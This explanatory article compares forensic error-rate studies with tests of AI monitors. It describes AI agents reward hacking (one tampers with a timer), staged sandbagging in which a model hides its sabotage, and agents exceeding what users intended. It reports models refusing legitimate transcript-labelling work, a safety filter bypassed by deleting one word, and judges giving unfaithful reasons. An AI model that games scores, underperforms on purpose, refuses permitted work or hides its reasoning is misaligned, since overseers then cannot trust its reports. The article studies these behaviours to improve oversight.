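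### Where "1 in 18" came from

PCAST found only one other properly designed fingerprint study. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, tested examiners for the Miami-Dade police. PCAST counted 42 false matches in 995 conclusive comparisons of different-source pairs, a rate of 4.2% (1 in 24) with an upper bound of 5.4% (1 in 18). The rate is surprisingly high because the team had not searched a large database for look-alikes, so its different-source pairs should have been easier to tell apart than the FBI's.

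In 35 of the 42 cases, the examiner seemed to have made a clerical error, though the Miami-Dade team could not be certain. Without those cases, the rate falls to seven in 960, or 0.7%, with an upper bound of 1 in 73. PCAST reported this figure too but kept 1 in 18 as the main one, because researchers should not remove errors after seeing the results.

Brandon Garrett, who had co-written the review of wrongful convictions, then told newspaper readers that a study had shown "a 1 in 18 error rate for fingerprint comparison". Christophe Champod, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, called this ridiculous. Kaye (2016), in *On a “Ridiculous” Estimate of an “Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons”*, agreed with Champod. He argued that 1 in 18 was an upper bound rather than an estimate, that the FBI study was better designed, and that most of the Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical.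 He also expected a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer to catch many of the mistakes. But he acknowledged that the bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample, and that applying test results to real casework is a larger source of uncertainty.

Kaye is right that 1 in 18 is a poor summary of the evidence, because it is the pessimistic end of the range from the less favourable of two studies. Still, an examiner who ticks the wrong box in a real case also incriminates the wrong person unless somebody notices. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners rechecked 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none of them, but the team did not report what happened to the other 27.

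A newer FBI study tested whether bigger databases had made fingerprint errors more likely. According to the draft instructions in Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022), examiners now search prints from 1.28 billion fingers, up from 580 million when the earlier study was done, and so may see closer look-alikes. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,224 responses from 156 examiners. Each examiner was due to judge 80 different-source and 20 same-source pairs, did not know the proportions, and could not skip or reorder the pairs, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026).

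On the different-source pairs, 0.2% of responses were false matches, 69.8% were correct exclusions, and the rest were inconclusive or rejected as unusable. About 0.3% of conclusive answers on these pairs were therefore wrong. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had raised the rate. On same-source pairs, examiners declared a match 62.6% of the time and wrongly excluded the finger 4.2% of the time.

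One participant made most of the false matches. Without that person, the false-match rate would have been less than half as high. The formula for the upper bound does not account for this, because it assumes that an error on one comparison does not make an error on the next more likely. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) questions that assumption, pointing out that it is unclear whether the examiners or the test cases are the units of the experiment. Someone testing a monitor could make a similar mistake by producing 300 versions of the story of the deleted test with different file names. A monitor that gets one version right will probably get nearly all of them right, so a perfect score would not show that its error rate on other sessions is below 1%.

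### When the right gun is always there

Firearms examiners compare the marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. For years, many studies of their accuracy used a closed set, in which every item the examiner received had come from one of a few guns, and test shots from each gun were provided. An examiner could get a perfect score by choosing the gun whose marks looked most similar each time, even if the resemblance was too weak to justify a match in a real case. Each answer also gave clues to the others, and the head of the US military's forensic laboratory compared the task to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

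PCAST examined four of these studies, in which examiners gave 10,230 answers in total. Two were wrong and 23 were inconclusive. Examiners may have known the set was closed even if nobody told them. In one study, the researchers acknowledged that examiners could have worked this out from the answer sheet.

Results changed sharply when the right gun could be missing. A Miami-Dade firearms study gave 165 examiners 15 items each, two of which came from a gun that was not among the choices. For those two, examiners gave 188 correct exclusions, 138 inconclusive answers and four false matches. In 2014 the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, made every comparison a separate problem. Each of 218 examiners received 15 cartridge cases, each paired with three test shots from a single gun. The examiners did not know that this gun had fired the case in five problems and not in the other ten. On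 the different-source problems, they gave 1,421 exclusions, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches, 20 of which came from just five examiners.

PCAST's figure of more than 100-fold slightly overstates the gap between the closed-set studies and these two. By PCAST's counts, the false-positive rate was about 106 times higher in the Miami-Dade study and 78 times higher in the Ames study. The rate of inconclusive answers was about 190 and 150 times higher, respectively. The closed sets probably account for most of the difference, but may not account for all of it, because the studies also used different guns. A test in which a monitor has to pick the one bad session from each batch of ten would have the same flaw, since real batches may contain none.

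Examiners who expect a match can report one where none exists. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, analysed a 2023 test from Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells proficiency tests to laboratories. Error rates on its firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and its president has said that the field favours easy tests. In the 2023 test, none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly all participants excluded it. On the other three, 19% of answers were false matches. Some participants later said they had assumed there had to be a match.

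Firearms examiners have taken part in more open-design studies since PCAST's report. In one, by the FBI and the Ames Laboratory, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons (Monson and colleagues, 2022, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*). The researchers made the comparisons deliberately hard by using steel ammunition and guns likely to leave misleadingly similar marks. The estimated false-positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, with 95% intervals reaching 1.4% and 1.6%. The false-negative rates were 2.9% and 1.9%, respectively. About four in five examiners made no errors of either kind.

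### Is "inconclusive" a wrong answer?

Low error rates in firearms studies depend on how researchers score inconclusive answers. In the 2014 Ames study, examiners reported about 10 false matches, 340 inconclusive answers and 650 exclusions per 1,000 different-source pairs. The table applies three scoring rules to these rounded numbers and to the answers on the three difficult bullets in the 2023 test.

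| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Ames study, per 1,000 pairs | 2023 bullet test |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 161 of 840 (19%) |
| Left out | 10 of 660 (1.5%) | 161 of 433 (37%) |
| Counted as errors | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 568 of 840 (68%) |

Some forensic scientists argue that an inconclusive answer can never be an error, because the examiner has made no claim about where the bullet came from. Bullets do sometimes carry too few marks to support a claim. After the 2023 test, a member of the firearms examiners' association compared two of the test kits and judged that the bullets in one supported a definite answer while those in the other did not, although the same guns had fired both sets. Counting inconclusive answers as errors also encourages guessing. One examiner in that test wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers,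 so gave the nearest definite conclusion.

Critics, including Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, reply that "inconclusive" is the wrong answer when the marks are good enough to settle the question. If "inconclusive" always counts as correct, an examiner who gives that answer every time has a perfect record. The association's committee accepted that some inconclusive answers are inappropriate, but Scurich and Albright complain that it gave no way to identify them. They would rather have examiners rate their confidence in every judgement, so that researchers could measure how well each person tells matches from non-matches.

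The error rates a scoring rule produces may influence whether testers keep it. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) reports that Collaborative Testing Services counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998, and seems to have stopped partly because of high error rates in firearms tests.

PCAST leaves inconclusive answers out of the error rate because counting them as correct can make the rate misleadingly low. Suppose a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusive answers count as correct, its error rate is 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong.

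The Ames column shows that examiners linked a cartridge case to the wrong gun 1% of the time, and that 35% of the time they failed to clear a gun that had not fired it. A defendant has reason to care about both rates, but telling a jury that 35% of such comparisons end in a false match would be misleading.

The 1% also may not hold in real cases, because it assumes that examiners are as cautious there as in tests. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that little is known about how much similarity examiners require in casework. If they declared a match for a tenth of those 340 uncertain pairs, there would be 44 false matches per 1,000 instead of 10. Similarly, an overseer whose monitor can answer "unsure" needs to know how often it does so, and whether it does so as often in ordinary use as in testing.

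### Volunteers and missing answers

Khan and Carriquiry argue that even a study that follows all of PCAST's advice cannot give an error rate for a whole profession if it relies on volunteers and ignores the questions they skip. Every black-box study they knew of had used volunteers, usually recruited by an email to members of a professional body. Ulery and colleagues had acknowledged that nobody has a list of all American fingerprint examiners from which to draw a random sample.

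The joint FBI and Ames study restricted participation further, accepting only qualified, active examiners who belonged to the firearms examiners' association and worked for an accredited public laboratory in the United States. Courts require none of these things of expert witnesses, except perhaps that they be qualified. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that only 38% were both current members of the association and public employees. Those 60 were not a representative sample either, but they show that the study's rules would have excluded many people who testify.

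Volunteers also drop out. Kaye notes that 284 examiners enrolled in the 2014 Ames study and 218 sent in answers. In the studies that Khan and Carriquiry could check, between 23% and 34% of those who enrolled answered no questions. Those who did answer sometimes left many questions blank. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that about 35% of the answers were missing in the joint FBI and Ames study.

Blank answers make the error rate look too low if examiners skip the questions they would have got wrong, though random skipping does little harm. As an invented example, suppose a study assigns 1,000 different-source pairs, and examiners answer 650 of them with an error rate of 0.7%. If they would have been wrong on 3.5% of the 350 they skipped, the true rate for the whole set is about 1.7%, more than twice the published figure. Nobody can rule out such a gap from the answered questions alone.

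Khan and Carriquiry looked for signs of this in a palm-print study that had released unusually detailed data. Of its 197 examiners, 49 had left more than half of their 75 comparisons unanswered. The study had linked two traits, working outside the United States and working in an unaccredited laboratory, to more errors, and examiners with either trait were also more likely to leave most of the test blank. Those employed outside the United States, for example, made up 19% of the 197 examiners but 29% of the 49. By chance alone, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise about 5% of the time for foreign employment and 3% of the time for unaccredited laboratories. Two other traits linked to errors showed no such pattern.

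That evidence is suggestive but weak, because two of the four comparisons only just passed the usual threshold. Examiners also answered more comparisons that they rated very easy (910) than very difficult (545), but this means little because we don't know how many of each they received. The palm-print study's researchers declined to release information about the unanswered comparisons. For the joint firearms study, an Ames researcher told Khan and Carriquiry that the FBI had not given permission to share the data. The team later published some of the data, but only for questions that examiners had answered.

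## How accurate are AI monitors when they are tested on known cases?

A black-box study of a monitor requires transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known. METR (2025) had been using monitors in its evaluations of new models without any such collection, so it built one called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). MALT holds 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Staff and contractors read 2,690 of these. They judged that 1,014 were harmless and that the other 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort an evaluation. The tests of monitors used only the transcripts that people had read.

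### METR's test

METR looked for two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. For example, one agent that was told to make a program run faster tampered with the clock so that the program would appear to take a thousandth of its real time. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill.

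Each monitor scored transcripts from 0 to 10 and gave a reason for each score. METR's staff had time to review about 5% of runs, so they set the cut-off at a 5% false-positive rate. At that cut-off, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

OpenAI's o4-mini missed the tampered clock and scored the run 0. Its stated reason was that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers", although the tampering was plainly visible in the code. A run with a score of 0 would not normally have reached an overseer.

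Nobody had told the agents to cheat in these reward hacking runs. But there were only 103 of them, so given sampling error alone, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. At least 44 of the runs came from a single model, OpenAI's o3, and a monitor that recognises one of o3's tricks may recognise many of them. METR also found the runs partly by investigating odd scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". Subtler hacks were less likely to be found this way and are probably harder for a monitor to catch, so the 87% detection rate may be too high.

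METR's researchers staged the sandbagging by instructing one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to underperform in various ways and avoid getting caught. Its reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so they had another model edit the mentions out. In one transcript, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". A monitor that catches an agent whose chain of thought states its intentions this openly may not catch one that hides them. The researchers also looked for natural sandbagging, but found none of the severe kinds. They warned that a skilled sandbagger could look just like a weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* supports that warning. Its auditors could not reliably tell sandbagging models from harmless ones, and models that imitated a weaker model defeated the methods that looked only at behaviour.

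The harmless runs were also easier to judge than those in an ordinary queue. When testing for reward hacking, METR left out runs with other kinds of odd behaviour, such as giving up early. When it put those runs back, the monitors raised more false alarms. Fingerprint examiners likewise made more false matches on look-alike prints than on random pairs.

### Newer models, and two that refused

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with the same prompt and added three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

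Newer models may not account for all of the improvement on reward hacking. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, attributes a 98% detection rate to GPT-5, which had also been METR's best monitor. METR ran GPT-5 with extended thinking switched off and publicly released only about two-thirds of its transcripts, so different settings or cases could explain much of the gain. The sandbagging figure barely changed, perhaps because some of the remaining cases leave no trace in the transcript.

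Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a reworded prompt would have got them to do it, but kept the original so that the results would be comparable with METR's. The refusals create a problem similar to that of the missing answers in the firearms studies. The published rates cover only the models that labeled the transcripts, so a developer who wanted to use Opus 5 as a monitor could not use them to judge its accuracy.

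A model that refuses only some transcripts causes a different problem, because it may refuse the worst ones. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) encountered this problem when testing a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe. One version of the monitor reviewed every action, and a cheaper version reviewed only actions picked out by a set of rules. Anthropic's safety filters rejected some of the requests, mostly for unsafe runs. They rejected one request because the agent's task was to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds, and accepted it when the researchers removed that word.

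The researchers counted every refusal as a flag. They also let the monitor answer "suspicious" instead of "malicious" and counted three suspicious actions in a run as a flag. The table shows how much these choices affect the results.

| Scoring rule | Every action: detection rate | Every action: false-positive rate | Selected actions: detection rate | Selected actions: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
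| As published | 81.5% | 11.8% | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Refusals ignored | At least 64.2% | At least 8.8% | At least 55.6% | At least 4.4% |
| "Suspicious" answers never add up to a flag | 61.7% | 7.4% | 63.0% | 4.4% |

Counting a refusal as a flag makes sense in practice because a person then looks at the run. But it credits the monitor with a judgement it never made, and the overseer gets no stated reason. In the cheaper version, 14 of the 59 detections depended entirely on a refusal.

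Zhang and colleagues also removed the hardest cases. A program that inspected the computer's final state and an AI judge each labeled every run safe or unsafe, and the researchers kept only runs on which the two agreed. They dropped runs in which an agent tried to do harm and failed. Even among these clear cases, the false-positive rate was unstable. The cheaper version flagged 4 of 68 safe runs in the final test (5.9%), but 8 of 33 (24.2%) in an earlier batch held back to check the researchers' tuning.

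### Cheating or honest failure

Agents fail honestly far more often than they cheat, and both can give an agent a higher score than its work deserves. Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can tell cheating from honest failure in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. The agent had to match four fictional orders to their delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. It could also fail honestly by recording the wrong quantities.

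Software labelled each run by replaying it with the suspected trick undone and checking whether the score fell. This avoids disagreements between human labellers, but it cannot distinguish deliberate cheating from confusion.

Kezendirane fixed the pass mark before collecting the data, as PCAST had asked forensic researchers to do. To pass, a monitor had to flag no more than 20% of honest failures and reach an AUC of at least 0.70. AUC here is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen cheating run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The main test had 14 cheating runs and 35 honest failures.

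| Monitor | Cheating runs caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, told to flag anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, told to flag only the two known tricks | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to flag anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules with no AI model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the instructions for Llama 8B, a small model, made it miss less cheating but raise more false alarms. Gemini, a more capable model, passed, but it caught 9 of 14 cheating cases, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 84%, and the uncertainty range for its AUC extended below the pass mark. The two rules did best because their author already knew which tricks to look for.

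All the monitors in the table had the full log of the agent's actions and a computed list of what each action changed. The list did not clearly help. Without it, Llama 8B flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20 when looking for the two known tricks, and Gemini caught 11 cheating runs instead of 9 but also flagged 3 honest failures instead of 1.

Kezendirane also defined a view in which the monitor sees only the task and the agent's final report, but published error rates only for monitors that had the log. An example in the paper shows why a report alone is poor evidence. An agent that drops three unfinished orders from its list can truthfully report that everything on the list is complete, while an agent that recorded two wrong quantities by mistake reports more success than it achieved. A monitor that saw only the task and the reports would have little basis for deciding which agent had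 cheated.

The monitors did worse on a trick that neither the instructions nor the rules mentioned. Scripted agents completed extra orders from outside the task, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini flagged none of 30 such runs, even when its instructions covered any action that inflates the score. It judged the larger batch of 25 runs under several prompts and views, and 82 of its 100 explanations for that batch mentioned the extra work. An overseer who read these explanations might have spotted the trick despite the monitor's verdict.

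Llama 8B had the opposite problem, with correct verdicts but false explanations. With the full log but not the extra list, it correctly flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar-looking honest failures. But every explanation included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. An overseer who checked the explanations against the log might have dismissed 25 correct flags.

In the same batch, Gemini flagged 7 of the 25 honest failures (28%), compared with 3 of 35 (9%) in the main test with the same instructions and view. So a false-positive rate measured on one set of harmless runs may not hold on another.

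The study used one invented task, weak agents and runs of at most 30 actions. Real transcripts can be far longer, and Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger (2026) in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

### One monitor with two very different miss rates

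Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor approves or blocks actions so the user does not have to. Anthropic built it to stop an agent from doing more than the user intended, such as deleting remote copies of code because it misread an instruction.

According to gu-log (2026), a blog that reproduces Anthropic's figures, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Testing only on these synthetic cases would have given a miss rate a third as high as the one on real cases, although they involved a different kind of misbehaviour.

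*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but it was unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, across the test's 253 actions, the monitor missed 115 of the 142 it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (20%). Some of the missed actions were file edits that the monitor did not review.

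The 81% and 17% figures can both be correct because they come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic took its cases from ordinary use, while the independent researchers wrote tasks to fall near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. Which figure is more useful to an overseer depends on how often the agent's instructions are ambiguous.

A monitor that misses 17% may still be better than manual review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes several kinds of tests, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because tired users approve commands carelessly.

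### Who decides the right answer

Most monitor tests rely on a person or another AI model to judge whether an agent misbehaved, and those judges disagree. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people checked 30 runs from a test of office agents for policy violations and agreed on 27. Their final labels marked five runs as violations, and a committee of three AI models found only one of them. The committee matched the labels on 24 of the 30 runs, one fewer than a monitor that never flagged anything would have matched.

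Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.52 between the two people and 0.14 between the people and the committee. *AlphaDiana* (2026), which had people and an AI model label agents' errors, found a kappa of 0.47 between two people and an average of 0.54 between the model and each person. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is high enough to treat the labels as settled fact.

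How well AI judges agree with human labels also depends on the question. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three people labelled 200 cases by majority vote. AI judges agreed strongly with these labels on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action across a long log.

Wrong labels can make a monitor seem less accurate than it is. METR estimated that 6% of MALT's 8,229 presumed-harmless runs, which nobody had fully checked, are mislabelled. If the mislabelled runs all contain misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%, which is above METR's 5% limit. Wrong labels can also hide a monitor's errors if the people who set the labels miss the same things the monitor does.

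Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used AI models to search natural transcripts for flaws in the standard tests that researchers give to agents, such as answers left where the agent could find them. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, detection rates ranged from 17% to 93% and false-positive rates from 3% to 16%. With the same instructions for finding broken tools, GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. The human graders could see the AI models' output before they decided, which may have biased their labels towards it. They also often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

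Mohl and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate of a detection rate requires about 100 confirmed bad cases. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% are bad, or about 5,000 if 2% are. Many testers stage their bad cases because finding real ones takes so much reading.

### What the measured rates can support

Hall and Thompson concluded that monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Such an estimate does not require every verdict to be right. If a monitor has detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*, and the base rate is *b*, the monitor flags a share *q* = *db* + *f*(1 − *b*) of runs, so *b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*). For example, if a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate flags 3.76% of runs, the estimated base rate is 2%.

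When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true false-positive rate in that example were 3%, the base rate would be only about 0.9%. Measured false-positive rates changed by a factor of three or four between batches in two of these studies, so anyone estimating a rare behaviour also needs people to check a sample of the flags. Monitors are more reliable for measuring common behaviours, or large differences between two agents doing the same work.

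The results also support using a monitor to choose which transcripts people read. In an Anthropic experiment with three planted saboteurs, an automated auditor working alone identified only one. A person who read some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour found the evidence needed to catch the other two.

Low detection rates can go out of date quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found that the best AI models' detection rate for errors in policy research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. Catching an agent that may be hiding something is a different task, but a monitor's score from 2025 is still a poor guide to what a newer monitor can do.

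None of these tests shows that a monitor catches every case. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 independent bad runs without a miss, but MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking. A good average rate also doesn't establish what happened in a particular incident. When METR (2026) investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it had over a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to what it called "often-unreliable AI agents".

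## Do a monitor's stated reasons show what produced its verdict?

A detection rate shows how often a monitor flags bad transcripts, but not what in a transcript leads it to do so. The monitor's stated reason shows this only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the verdict. An overseer can easily mistake a reason for faithful because it is plausible (it convinces the reader) or true (the facts it cites are correct).

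How plausible an explanation seems depends on the reader, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Technical terms may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is flawed. Expertise also helps a reader check whether a stated reason is true, since a programmer can open step 47 and see what the agent did. It does not help them check whether the reason is faithful, because someone can know everything about the code without knowing what the monitor reacted to.

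A false reason can still be the one that produced the verdict. If Llama 8B flagged runs in Kezendirane's test because it misread the log, its false claims about removed orders faithfully reported why it flagged them.

A specific reason may still not be what produced the verdict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model checks whether a judge's reason names a substantive difference between two answers. Generic praise such as "more complete" fails. The test filters out empty reasons, but a judge that always picked the longer answer and then looked for a real flaw in the shorter one would pass.

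### Planting a cause

Nobody can read the cause of a verdict off a model's output, so testers plant a cause and see whether the stated reason mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. Run the model on an item and record its verdict.
2. Add a cue that should not matter, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again.
3. Pick out the items on which the verdict changed.
4. Count how many of the stated reasons for those items mention the cue.

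For the deleted test, the cue might be a line at the top of the transcript naming the agent's developer. Suppose the monitor gives the session a suspicion score of 86 when the line names an outside contractor and 40 when it names the company's own team, and both reports mention only the deletion. The change in that line then accounts for the 46-point difference, but an overseer couldn't tell this from either report.

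Testers have to rule out accidental changes in the verdict. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can give different answers to the same input, and that removing a comma can change its prediction. If a tester adds a sentence and the verdict changes, adding any other sentence might have changed it too. Swapping two labels is a better test because both versions contain the same words.

Researchers first used this test on models answering questions. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models steered towards an answer wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning what had steered them. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in the questions they gave to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The models often followed the hints but rarely acknowledged them.

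### What AI judges leave out

An AI judge compares or grades other systems' answers, which is closer to a monitor's job. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labeled each text with an invented date (1950 or 2025) or source (human, expert, language model or unknown), then swapped the labels and ran the judges again.

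On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Swapping the dates therefore changed at least 30 of its 100 verdicts, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these totals. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini. Labelling one factual answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Some of the other shifts were only three or four points, which could be noise in a sample of 100.

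The judges produced 3,400 reasons in all, and not one mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

The design may have encouraged this omission. The instructions told the judges to consider correctness and clarity, which invites reasons about those qualities. They also asked for the winner first and the reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so each judge had committed to a verdict before it wrote its reason. A monitor that gives its score before its explanation has the same weakness. A date can also be sensible to consider, since a scientific answer from 1950 may be outdated. In those cases, failing to mention the date was a greater fault than using it.

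*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows how the date labels affected five of the judges. A shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text after the swap.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: reasons mentioning the date | Stories: shift | Stories: reasons mentioning the date |
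|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, never mentioned the date on the stories, though its verdicts shifted by 71 points. On factual answers, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. On the stories, their verdicts shifted nearly as much, but the two models almost never mentioned the date. So a tester who found that Qwen disclosed the date on factual answers would have been wrong to expect the same on stories.

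All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on answers with and without citations. When they chose an answer with citations, they consistently described it as better supported or easier to verify, so they did disclose what seems to have swayed them. But they also mentioned the citations in some cases where they declared a tie. A judge can notice a cue without using it, so counting mentions can overstate how faithful its reasons are as well as understate it.

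A planted cue also tests only for influences the tester thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that sway a model's decisions but never appear among its stated reasons. It reports finding one such factor when Claude Sonnet 4 judged loan applications.

These judges evaluated answers, stories and applications rather than an agent's transcript. Tests of monitors tend to check only the verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, measures whether monitors detect misbehaviour, but not whether they identify the step responsible or what triggered it. Monitors may do better than these judges, because a deleted file is more definite evidence than the quality of a story. Until someone runs the cue test on a particular monitor, its developer has little basis for calling its reasons faithful.

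### Writing down the evidence first

If judges fit their reasons to a verdict they have already reached, one remedy is to make them record the evidence before they decide. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried this with five small open models that compared summaries of documents. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. But the summaries were labelled as if a language model had written one and older summarising software the other.

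Some judges gave a verdict and a short explanation. Others considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. A third group wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. After each verdict, the researchers told the judge that the labels had been swapped.

| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
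|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Set criteria, then verdict | 76–82% |
| Locked notes, then scores, then verdict | 5–22% |

The improvement is large, but faithfulness may not explain all of it. Without labels, the judges that wrote notes before their verdict called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, while those giving a direct verdict almost never did. A judge that picks a winner between two equal summaries can easily switch, so the extra ties probably account for some of the stability. Looking again might also change some verdicts by itself, but the study never had judges do so without a correction. And wrong labels alone barely moved the direct judges towards the summary the labels favoured, which would be surprising if labels drove their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

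Another experiment in the study suggests that a more structured reason is not necessarily a more reliable one. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which moved direct verdicts towards that summary by 4 to 11 points, verdicts reached through set criteria by 9 to 14, and verdicts reached from locked notes by at most 2. The explanations organised by criteria were also the most likely to echo the padding, perhaps because a judge that has to comment on completeness treats extra words as a sign of it.

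### What fingerprint examiners changed

Fingerprint examiners can also fit their evidence to a verdict. They justify a match by pointing to minutiae (places where a ridge ends or splits) that appear in both the crime-scene mark and the suspect's print. British examiners once worked to a standard of 16 such points. *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that some would reach an "inner conviction" and then use the suspect's print to "tease the points out" of the mark.

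Ulery and colleagues used a white-box study, which tracks how people reach a decision as well as scoring it, to measure how much fingerprint examiners revise their evidence. Each of 170 examiners received 22 pairs of prints. The software first showed only the print from the scene, and the examiner marked its minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. It then showed the known print alongside, let the examiner revise the markings, and recorded every change.

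Fingerprint examiners added or deleted minutiae in 90.3% of the comparisons they correctly declared a match, but in only 28.1% of those they correctly excluded. Some matches depended on the additions. In 140 cases, examiners declared a match with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae, and in 85 of these they had marked fewer than six of those minutiae before they saw the known print.

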